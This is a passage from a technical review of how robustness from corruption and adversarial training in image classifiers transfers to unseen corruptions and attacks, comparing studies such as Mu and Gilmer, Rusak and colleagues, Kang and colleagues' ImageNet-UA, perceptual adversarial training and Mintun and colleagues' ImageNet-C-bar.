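Mu and Gilmer also tested three adversarially trained networks from earlier papers, which made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the plain network. One of them, trained with PGD, averaged 80.1% accuracy, including clean digits, against 91.2% for the plain network. It was less accurate than the plain network on brightness (44.6% against 97.3%) and fog (65.2% against 91.7%), but more accurate on Canny edges (79.8% against 67.2%). Mu and Gilmer point to the thresholding that L∞ training produces on MNIST, which works for small pixel changes but fails when the whole background gets brighter.

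The adversarially trained networks differed from the standard one in architecture as well as training. Rusak and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, and the adversarially trained one still did worse, with 75.6% accuracy against 86.9%. On ImageNet-C, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy and the standard one 39.2%.

### Studies that found broader transfer

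Rusak and colleagues were more optimistic about noise training. Their ResNet-50 trained at the single heavier noise strength had a ratio of 0.15 when the matched gain is averaged over all three noise corruptions of ImageNet-C. Its gain on the other twelve corruptions was uneven. Accuracy rose by 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur, and these four accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on the twelve. Accuracy did not change on brightness or contrast, and it fell by 2 points on fog. The four corruptions with the largest gains all destroy fine detail, so noise training may work partly by making a network rely less on that detail.

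Rusak and colleagues raised average accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4% by training on Gaussian noise alone, a larger gain than Mu and Gilmer obtained from thirty corruptions. About half of the gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. Mu and Gilmer's plain network already scored 91.7% on fog, so it had far less room to improve there. Accuracy on translation, the corruption that benefited most in the leave-one-out experiment, stayed at about 56%. Rusak and colleagues also tuned the noise strength on MNIST-C itself.

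In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) trained ResNet-152 networks on one corruption at a time and tested them on the others, using five datasets that included birds, cars and animals. The corruptions were elastic deformation, occlusion by a large dot, a wave-like distortion, Gaussian noise, reduced colour saturation and blur, each strong enough to lower the accuracy of a network trained without corruptions by ten percentage points. Training on elastic deformation, occlusion or waves transferred best to the other corruptions. Training on Gaussian noise transferred least, and on the animal dataset it made some results worse than training without corruptions. Most networks trained on other corruptions also did badly on Gaussian noise.

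In a follow-up, *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network on elastic deformation, occlusion, noise and reduced saturation together. The network recovered an average of 8.9 of the roughly ten lost points on those four, and 6.0 points on waves and blur, which were left out of training. The rough transfer ratio is 0.67 (6.0/8.9), several times higher than in the MNIST-C experiment.

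This figure needs some discounting, partly because the training also raised accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 points, so part of the gain had nothing to do with corruptions. Subtracting 1.6 points from both gains lowers the ratio to 0.60. The wave distortion also looks similar to elastic deformation. The two gains come from different tests, and although setting every corruption to cause the same ten-point loss makes them more comparable, some losses may be easier to recover than others.

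### Why the results differ

The severity of the corruptions may explain some of the difference between these ratios. Rusak and colleagues note that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise, and the ratios do fall as the corruptions get stronger: 0.67 when an untreated network loses ten points of accuracy, 0.15 when noise cuts its accuracy from 76% to 27%, and at most 0.12 when it is close to chance. But severity can't be the whole explanation, because the MNIST-C corruptions lower the untreated network's accuracy by only about nine points on average, and their ratio is still only 0.17.

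The training procedure matters too. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and kept half of every batch clean. They got worse results when they trained from scratch. They also compared their method with an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, who trained an Inception v3 network from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C before and after noise training.

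| Experiment | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve corruptions | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, Inception v3 | 35.2% → 38.9% | 39.4% → 43.4% | 1.07 |
| Rusak and colleagues, Inception v3 | 40.3% → 59.9% | 42.0% → 46.9% | 0.25 |
| Rusak and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 26.7% → 58.0% | 42.3% → 47.1% | 0.15 |

Better noise training raised the gain on noise from under 4 points to as much as 31, while the gain on the other twelve corruptions stayed between 4 and 5 points. The sevenfold variation in the ratio of the two gains therefore came almost entirely from the gain on noise. Some of the apparent disagreement in this literature may arise the same way, with some researchers focusing on the few points of transfer and others on how small they are next to the gain on the corruption used in training.

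The variety of the training corruptions probably matters too. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports little or even negative transfer beyond pixel noise, but also reports that training on combinations of differently shaped noise improved robustness to most other corruption types. Variety alone is not enough, since Mu and Gilmer's network gained little from thirty corruptions.

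### Newer experiments

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used convolutional networks. A more recent one leaves out whole families of corruptions, to avoid training on corruptions related to the one being tested. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) sorted corruptions of medical images into five families: digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific, such as air bubbles on a microscope slide. They trained a ResNet-18 on all families except the one under test, and repeated this for each family across 12 datasets.

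They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 50 for random guessing and 100 for perfect ranking of the classes. The average AUC was 84.1 without augmentation. It rose by 4.0 points when training left out the tested group and by 9.2 when training included all groups, a ratio of 0.43. This ratio ranged from 0.10 on microscope images of tissue to 0.67 on breast ultrasound.

This is more transfer than in the MNIST-C experiment, despite the stricter split. However, RandAugment, a general-purpose method that applies random changes to properties such as colour, contrast and sharpness, gained 3.9 points without using the medical corruptions. Much of the 4.0 points may therefore come from the general benefit of augmentation, especially as the gains tended to be larger on the smaller datasets. The comparison is imperfect because some of RandAugment's changes resemble the test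 corruptions.

Two papers from 2026 trained the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, on one kind of corruption and tested it on others. This is closer to the single-corruption experiments of 2018 than to leaving one corruption out of a large collection. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) trained separate copies on Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. Blur training raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but accuracy on noisy pictures changed little or not at all. Noise training improved accuracy on noisy pictures but not on blurred ones.

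In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) found some transfer with a different schedule, which interrupts training on clean images with occasional epochs of noisy ones. With Gaussian noise, the transformer's mean corruption error on the non-noise corruptions of ImageNet-C fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Their averages imply a fall of about 5 points on the noise corruptions, which would make the ratio roughly 0.5, although small errors in the averages could change it substantially. For a ResNet-50 trained with impulse noise, the error on non-noise corruptions fell from 88.1% to 86.2%.

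The two transformer results may differ because one experiment was much smaller. Gao and colleagues trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000, so they could easily have missed a change of two or three points. Wiemann and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet set and averaged five runs over twelve corruptions, which was enough to detect an effect of that size.

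## Adversarially trained image classifiers tested against other attacks

An adversarially trained model can fail a test that permits exactly the same set of changes as its training and only searches that set with a different algorithm. This is a much smaller difference than testing on a corruption left out of training, which is a different kind of change from those the model was trained on.

### The same perturbation set, searched differently

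The attack that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's loss, then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Multi-step attacks such as PGD take smaller steps and recompute the directions after each one.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet with a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The table shows accuracy at ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale.

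| Attack at test time | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| Five steps towards the least likely class | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Five steps away from the correct class | 28.1% | 25.2% |

On the matched test, the attack seems to have almost no effect on the trained network. Splitting the same attack into five steps lowers accuracy to 7.5%, for a transfer ratio of 0.04. The other five-step attack has a slightly negative ratio. All of these attacks stay inside the same L∞ ball, so every test would count as matched if a perturbation family were defined only by its permitted changes.

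When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network scored 87.6% on attacked pictures and 76.6% on unaltered ones, which means the attack was not working. They attribute this to label leaking, in which the network can learn to recognise the correct label from the change to the picture, because FGSM uses that label to compute its step and changes the picture in a simple, predictable way. They recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the correct label. That may not be enough, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels.

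Training against a one-step attack can also succeed by weakening the attack itself. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that this training has a degenerate solution, in which a linear approximation no longer describes the model's loss. A one-step attack relies on that approximation, so it misses harmful changes to the input that a better search can still find.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that small differences can determine whether adversarial training succeeds or fails. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

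| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | the original picture | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step | random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step | random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step | random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | | | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The two networks that scored zero still classify unaltered pictures well, and one of them has the best accuracy in the table. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which this happens around the thirteenth pass. Accuracy under PGD drops suddenly while accuracy under FGSM jumps, on both training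 and test pictures. Testing only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would therefore make the network seem much more robust.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the training examples lack variety. An attack that starts from the original picture changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may become robust only at those values. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful changes did tend to lie between the centre of the perturbation ball and its edge.

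Robust accuracy can also depend on the random seed. On MNIST, an older random-start recipe averaged 34.6% robust accuracy over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so a single run is weak evidence of how robust the recipe is.

A five-step PGD test on one small batch of training pictures is enough to detect the collapse. Stopping training as soon as that score fell raised the two failed settings to 38.9% and 40.4%, though accuracy on unaltered pictures was then only about 71%. One-step training does not always give false robustness. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could calculate the exact robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 without using an attack, and it was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. *SORA* (2026), a method for fast adversarial training, still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging which methods avoid the collapse.

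### Transfer between types of attack

A better search can't help if the attacker uses changes outside the set used in training. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. They trained each network against one of five attacks: L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping, or a JPEG attack that alters the frequency values a JPEG file uses to store a picture. They tested every network on all five types, each at six or seven strengths, for 32 attacks in total.

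Elastic training transferred worst. Training against strong elastic warps generally raised accuracy on strong warps and lowered it on every other type of attack. L2 training looked slightly better than the more popular L∞ training, since it gave slightly lower accuracy on L∞ attacks but higher accuracy on all the others.

How much robustness seems to transfer depends heavily on the severity of the attack. In a later paper, Kang and colleagues plot the accuracy of an L2-trained network under elastic attacks of increasing strength. The network appears to defend well against weak elastic attacks, but its robustness does not transfer to strong ones. A weak attack does little damage, so a small amount of robustness is enough to resist it. Attacks that are too severe hide any transfer, because every model scores near zero.

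Kang and colleagues propose two limits on the severity of each attack. At the lowest severity, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unaltered pictures. At the highest, the attack should either substantially reduce accuracy even for a model trained against it, or confuse people. To show the effect of ignoring these limits, they chose mismatched ranges from their own results, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

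### ImageNet-UA in 2020

Kang and colleagues turned these recommendations into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"). The 2020 version adds attacks that optimize fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture), for a total of eight attack types at six severities each. The researchers trained 48 models on ImageNet-100 and tested them with attacks that try to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

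Their score for one attack A is called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's accuracy under A at severity εₖ, and both sums run over the six severities. ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a ResNet-50 reaches at that severity when trained against A. For the L∞ attack, the six ATA values fall from 84.6% at ε = 1 to 12.9% at ε = 32 and average 60.5%. A UAR of 50 for this attack therefore means an average accuracy of about 30%, half of what training against it achieves.

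The mean score, mUAR, averages the UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Developers may train on L∞, L2 or anything else outside those six. Dividing by ATA serves much the same purpose as the transfer ratio, since it stops a hard attack from looking like a failure to transfer. Unlike UAR, the last column of this table subtracts the score of an untreated model, which is 7.3 on L∞ and 14.0 on mUAR.

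| L∞ training radius | Unaltered images | UAR on L∞ | mUAR | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 | |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |

Both scores rise up to a training radius of 4, so a developer who looked only at the L∞ score would lose little. Between 4 and 16, the L∞ score gains another 17 points while mUAR loses nearly 5, so the matched test gives higher scores to training that makes the model less robust, on average, to the other attacks.

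The drop does not seem to be explained by the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was nine points over the same range. At its best radius, L2 training produced a model with 76.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures, close to the 74.5% of the L∞ model with radius 16, but with a higher mUAR of 50.7. On the L∞ test, the L2 model scored 79.6 and the L∞ model 89.1. Ranking the two models by this usual test would put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares about unknown attacks.

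The transfer ratio for L2 training rose from 0.41 at the smallest radius to 0.52 at the largest. These ratios slightly overstate transfer to unforeseen attacks, because one of the six, L1, is closely related to L2. But Kang and colleagues report large improvements on all the attacks except fog, including unrelated ones such as snow and elastic warping.

Training on L∞ and L2 together used twice the computation and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. The small gain is disappointing but not very surprising, because Tramèr and Boneh had already found that training on several families achieves only a compromise between them, and here the extra family was close to the one already in training. AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images, but raised its L∞ score only from 2.7 to 6.1.

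### Eighteen new attacks in 2023

For the 2023 version, Kang and colleagues wrote eighteen new attacks and kept elastic warping from earlier work. Each attack has hidden variables, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the shape of wood-grain rings laid over the picture, and PGD searches for values that cause an error. Eight attacks make up the benchmark, and the other eleven are available for tuning, so developers don't need to tune on the test attacks.

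The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium severity. Unlike mUAR, it isn't divided by ATA, so the two scores aren't comparable. Human raters correctly classified 91.2% of the attacked pictures and 95.4% of the unaltered ones, so low scores reflect model failures rather than unreadable pictures.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | L∞, 4/255 | UA2 |
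|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The L∞-trained ResNet-50 gained 38.9 points on L∞ attacks and 8.4 on the unforeseen attacks, a ratio of 0.22. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network with no adversarial training, has no measurable L∞ robustness but scores almost twice as high as the ResNet-50 on the unforeseen attacks.

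Much of that difference comes from size and pretraining, so it is not a fair test of adversarial training. But a smaller ConvNeXt-V2, about as large as a ResNet-50, reaches 9.8% on the unforeseen attacks and 83.0% on unaltered pictures. A better architecture and pretraining therefore gave roughly the same unforeseen robustness as L∞ training and avoided its loss of more than twenty points on unaltered pictures. The gains from the two approaches also add up, since an adversarially trained ConvNeXt scored 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for a ConvNeXt of the same size without adversarial training.

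Kang and colleagues again recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but for these two ResNet-50s the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, on which the L2 model scored 39.7% and the L∞ model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 model averaged 10.2% and the L∞ model 10.4%.

The same paper also tested the eight attacks with random hidden variables in place of optimized ones. The ResNet-50 without adversarial training scored 55.2% on the random versions, and the L∞-trained one scored 40.6%. L∞ training made the network about 15 points worse on random versions of attacks such as snow and warping, but 8 points better on the optimized versions. The drop on random versions agrees with the poor results of adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C. A claim that robustness transfers to "snow" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how the snowflakes were chosen.

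DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection without labels, has the highest UA2 in the table, 27.7%, but the score may not be reliable. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the L∞ radius grew from 2/255 to 8/255. A radius four times as large should reduce accuracy far more, so PGD's search was probably failing. When Kang and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at every radius, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50's fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 could be inflated in the same way as the one-step scores of 2016.

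### Training for breadth

If a narrow training set is the problem, a developer can try to widen it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to cover every change too small for people to notice. They approximated human perception with a neural network. One feeds a picture x through the network, normalizes the activations of every layer and joins them into one long vector φ(x). The perceptual distance between two pictures is then

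d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) lets the attacker use any image x′ whose perceptual distance from the original image, d(x, x′), is at most ε. To check whether this distance matches what people see, online workers judged whether pairs of pictures looked different, giving about 14,000 answers. Across attacks and attack strengths, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average distance.

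The study also set five ordinary attacks to strengths that people noticed about equally often, so it compares families well. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100. Each transfer ratio is the total gain on the attacks absent from training, divided by the gain that direct training achieves on those attacks.

| Training | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Transfer ratio |
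|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | |
| L∞ | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.22 |
| L2 | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 0.59 |
| JPEG | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 0.15 |
| Spatial | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.03 |
| Recolouring | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.00 |
| PAT | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 0.76 |

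The transfer ratio for adversarial training depends so heavily on the perturbation family used in training that no value is typical. A network trained on recolouring attacks scores 69.3% against recolouring and almost 0% against the other attacks. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has the highest ratio by a wide margin. It also correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training.

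PAT's result of 0.76 deserves to be discounted somewhat, because it is closer to a result on attacks that resemble the training attacks than to one on held-out attacks. Dai and colleagues pointed out that PAT's training set already contains a large part of the test attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves found that nearly every picture vulnerable to the L2 or spatial attack was also vulnerable to their perceptual attack.

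The published averages slightly overstate the advantage of perceptual adversarial training (PAT) over L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues report a mean accuracy on unseen attacks of 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for L2 training. The L2 figure includes the perceptual attack, on which that model scored 0.5%, while PAT's figure excludes it because PAT trained on a version of it. On the four attacks that neither model trained on, the means are 48.6% and 39.2%, which reduces PAT's lead from about fifteen points to about nine.

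PAT trained the network against a fast, simplified perceptual attack. The full version of that attack, which belongs to the same perturbation family, cut the network's accuracy to 2.4%. The network is much more robust to the narrower attacks than to the broad set it was meant to cover, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

An independent re-test found an even smaller lead for PAT over L2 training. On the ImageNet-100 version of the 2023 benchmark, Kang and colleagues measured a UA2 of 3.2% for a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, 17.5% after L∞ training, 25.0% after L2 training and 26.2% after PAT. PAT's lead over L2 is therefore 1.2 points, or 3.6 using the lower L2 score in the paper's main text. The comparison slightly favours L2, because Kang and colleagues chose the L2 model that scored best on the benchmark. Adding Dai and colleagues' penalty on feature variation to PAT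 raised its UA2 to 29.5%, the highest of the group, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

Other ways of adding variety helped more on CIFAR-10. When Kang and colleagues combined L∞ training at 8/255 with PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training pictures with abstract patterns, UA2 rose from 41.4% to 47.4% and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 84.3% to 87.1%. In a separate comparison, a method that learns to generate varied training noise for several Lp balls scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary L∞ training. Networks trained against a single Lp attack reached about the same level when they had a thousand times more training pictures, all made by an image generator.

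### Results from 2025 and 2026

Continual robust training adapts a model to new attacks as they appear instead of preparing it for every attack in advance. Dai and colleagues assume that the developer learns of new attacks one by one and has a grace period to respond to each. During that period the model may do worse on the new attack, but afterwards it must meet a stricter standard on every attack known so far. The developer trains the model once for 100 passes through the data, then fine-tunes it for 10 more whenever a new attack appears.

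Fine-tuning on only the newest attack makes the model lose robustness to older ones. To limit this, Dai and colleagues apply their penalty on shifts in the class scores during fine-tuning as well as in the original training. In a sequence of L2, spatial and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised the share of images classified correctly under all three by 5.5 percentage points. Penalizing the effect of random noise takes less computation and also improved robustness to unknown attacks when used in the original training, but it could not replace their penalty during fine-tuning.

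This is a sensible plan for a system that its owner can update quickly. But once a model has been fine-tuned on an attack, that attack is no longer unforeseen, so only the accuracy before each update measures robustness to unknown attacks.

The largest recent comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 1,440 training configurations: 40 pretrained networks, two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures on each of six datasets. The study trained every model against L∞ attacks at 4/255, then tested it on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks and eleven common corruptions. Convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, ahead of transformers. Adversarial pretraining worked best when little computation was available for fine-tuning, but its benefits were limited in larger networks. The importance of pretraining is consistent with the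 2023 ConvNeXt results. However, L1 and L2 attacks are the most similar to L∞ attacks, and the study doesn't include optimized warping, recolouring or weather, so it probably overestimates robustness to unknown attacks.

*Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model. It reports consistently better results than competing adversarially trained networks on CIFAR corruptions that none of the networks had been trained on. These results measure robustness to random corruptions, which can change in the opposite direction from robustness to optimized attacks, as it did for the L∞-trained ResNet-50.

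Models are still far less robust to unforeseen attacks than people are on these tests. The best adversarially trained model in the 2023 table classified about a quarter of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about nine tenths for people. As of September 2026, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* describes the gains from training on several attacks, new losses, larger models and ensembles as limited. Its survey of earlier work reports that new losses improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, and that larger models and ensembles require too much computation to be practical.

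## Re-tests of published vision methods on new corruptions

Developers who try to make image classifiers robust usually report results on ImageNet-C, and many keep its fifteen corruptions out of training. To measure how far these results extend, researchers re-test methods that did well on ImageNet-C, without changing them, on corruptions chosen to differ from the benchmark's.

A developer who never trains on blur may still have chosen a method because it scored well on ImageNet-C's blurs. Leaving blur out of training doesn't reveal this kind of selection, which only corruptions the developer did not have in mind can expose. However, the new corruptions may simply be harder. Researchers can limit this problem by setting the severities so that an untreated model makes about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C's. They can also test whether models whose robustness has some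 other source get worse too. Mintun and colleagues did both.

### How overlaid copies imitate motion blur

They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, training several classifiers, each on one kind of image change such as shifting or recolouring. They made every training image by overlaying randomly changed copies of a picture. Then they tested the classifiers on motion blur, which none had trained on. The classifiers trained on geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean pictures, but those trained on colour changes did no better than it.

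This may be because the training images overlay shifted copies of a picture, which smears its edges much as a moving camera does. A developer can therefore delete every blur from the training code and still train on images that resemble blurred ones.

To find out whether such resemblances matter in general, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of how close a training scheme comes to a corruption. They took a classifier trained on ordinary pictures and let h(x) stand for the activations of its last hidden layer on a picture x. They then described an image change t by the average shift it causes in those activations:

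f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

E averages over a fixed sample of pictures. Two changes count as similar if they shift the activations in the same way, even if their code has nothing in common and they alter different pixels. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖₂

A is a large random sample of the augmentations that the scheme produces, and E[f(c)] is the average of f(c) over random instances c of the corruption. The measure is the distance from the average instance of the corruption to the nearest augmentation in the sample.

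Mintun and colleagues justify using the nearest augmentation instead of the average one with another small experiment, in which they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the average augmentation moved steadily further from the corruption, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks are often good at memorizing rare examples, so an occasional close match is enough. A scheme that sometimes produces something like noise and sometimes something like blur can therefore help with both, even though its average resembles neither.

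### Distance as a predictor of error

The main test of the measure used nine basic image changes. Five were geometric (two shears, two shifts and rotation) and four altered colours or brightness. Each subset of the nine is a different augmentation scheme, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a small classifier with each scheme and measured its error on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C.

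For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that the schemes fall in the same order whether sorted by distance or by error. The highest values were 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The other three corruptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). With features from a different network, the same three had the lowest correlations, and ten of the other twelve stayed above 0.6.

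This correlation could have another cause, because a scheme built from more basic changes produces a more varied sample. Its nearest member therefore tends to be closer to any given corruption, and the variety might lower the error for an unrelated reason. But the effects depended on which change was included. Solarizing a picture inverts its brighter tones, which can create bright pixels, as impulse noise does. Including it cut the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Including horizontal shifts instead cut the distance to motion blur, with little effect on the distance to impulse noise. In both cases the error fell along with the distance.

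Mintun and colleagues generated 100,000 AugMix augmentations, sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed subsets. Training on about 1,000 randomly chosen augmentations worked as well as full AugMix, which normally draws about five million. Training on only the hundred or so nearest augmentations worked slightly better than full AugMix. Choosing the nearest augmentations gained at most about one percentage point, while choosing the most distant ones lost about five.

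The network may not need to learn much to get part of the benefit. Many classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages collected during training. Mintun and colleagues took a classifier trained on ordinary pictures and updated only these averages to match the augmented pictures. Distance still predicted error, though less well than after full training.

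### How ImageNet-C-bar was built

If resemblance to the benchmark explains much of a method's success, the method should do worse on corruptions that do not resemble it. Mintun and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C), as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each had ten severities, all weak enough that people could still make sense of the picture.
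2. They assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each, choosing the severities so that an ordinary classifier's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each candidate, they measured how far each new corruption lay from the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C, using the same features as before but comparing averages, since both sides were now corruptions.
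4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to this distance and kept the top ten.

The second step matters because stronger distortions tend to lie further away. Without a limit on the error, the procedure would probably have selected the hardest corruptions at their highest severities. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they could not choose corruptions on which a particular method would do badly.

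The ten remaining corruptions are blue sample noise, plasma noise, brown noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction (the distortion seen through rippling water). Most are less natural than fog or motion blur, which is a weakness for predicting performance outdoors but matters less for testing whether robustness extends to unfamiliar changes.

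### Results on the new corruptions

The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 classifiers on both sets, so lower is better. AutoAugment applies a learned selection of image changes, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training pictures in the styles of artworks. ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through a damaged neural network.

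| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Transfer ratio | Ratio without blue sample noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
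| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 0.65 | 0.21 |

All seven methods have higher error on the new set, although the baseline's error is slightly lower there. The share of each method's gain that carries over ranges from 13% to 65%.

The ranking changes too. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian is practically tied with AugMix and beats AutoAugment by almost six points. On ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian is the worst of the seven methods, about four points behind AugMix and one behind AutoAugment.

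Some of the differences between the ratios are too small to interpret. AutoAugment's 0.65 comes from gains of only 3.1 and 2.0 points, and repeated training runs varied by a few tenths of a point. The ANT and DeepAugment figures come from published models with different training settings, so the baseline is not quite the right comparison for them. The gap between Patch Gaussian and AugMix is large enough to interpret despite these problems.

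### Corruptions that drive the average

The last column of the table leaves out blue sample noise, on which every method improved. ANT nearly halved the error on it, from 68.6% to 35.8%. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue sample noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure, possibly because impulse noise adds bright pixels and blue sample noise adds dark ones. It seems better to treat blue sample noise as a look-alike of impulse noise.

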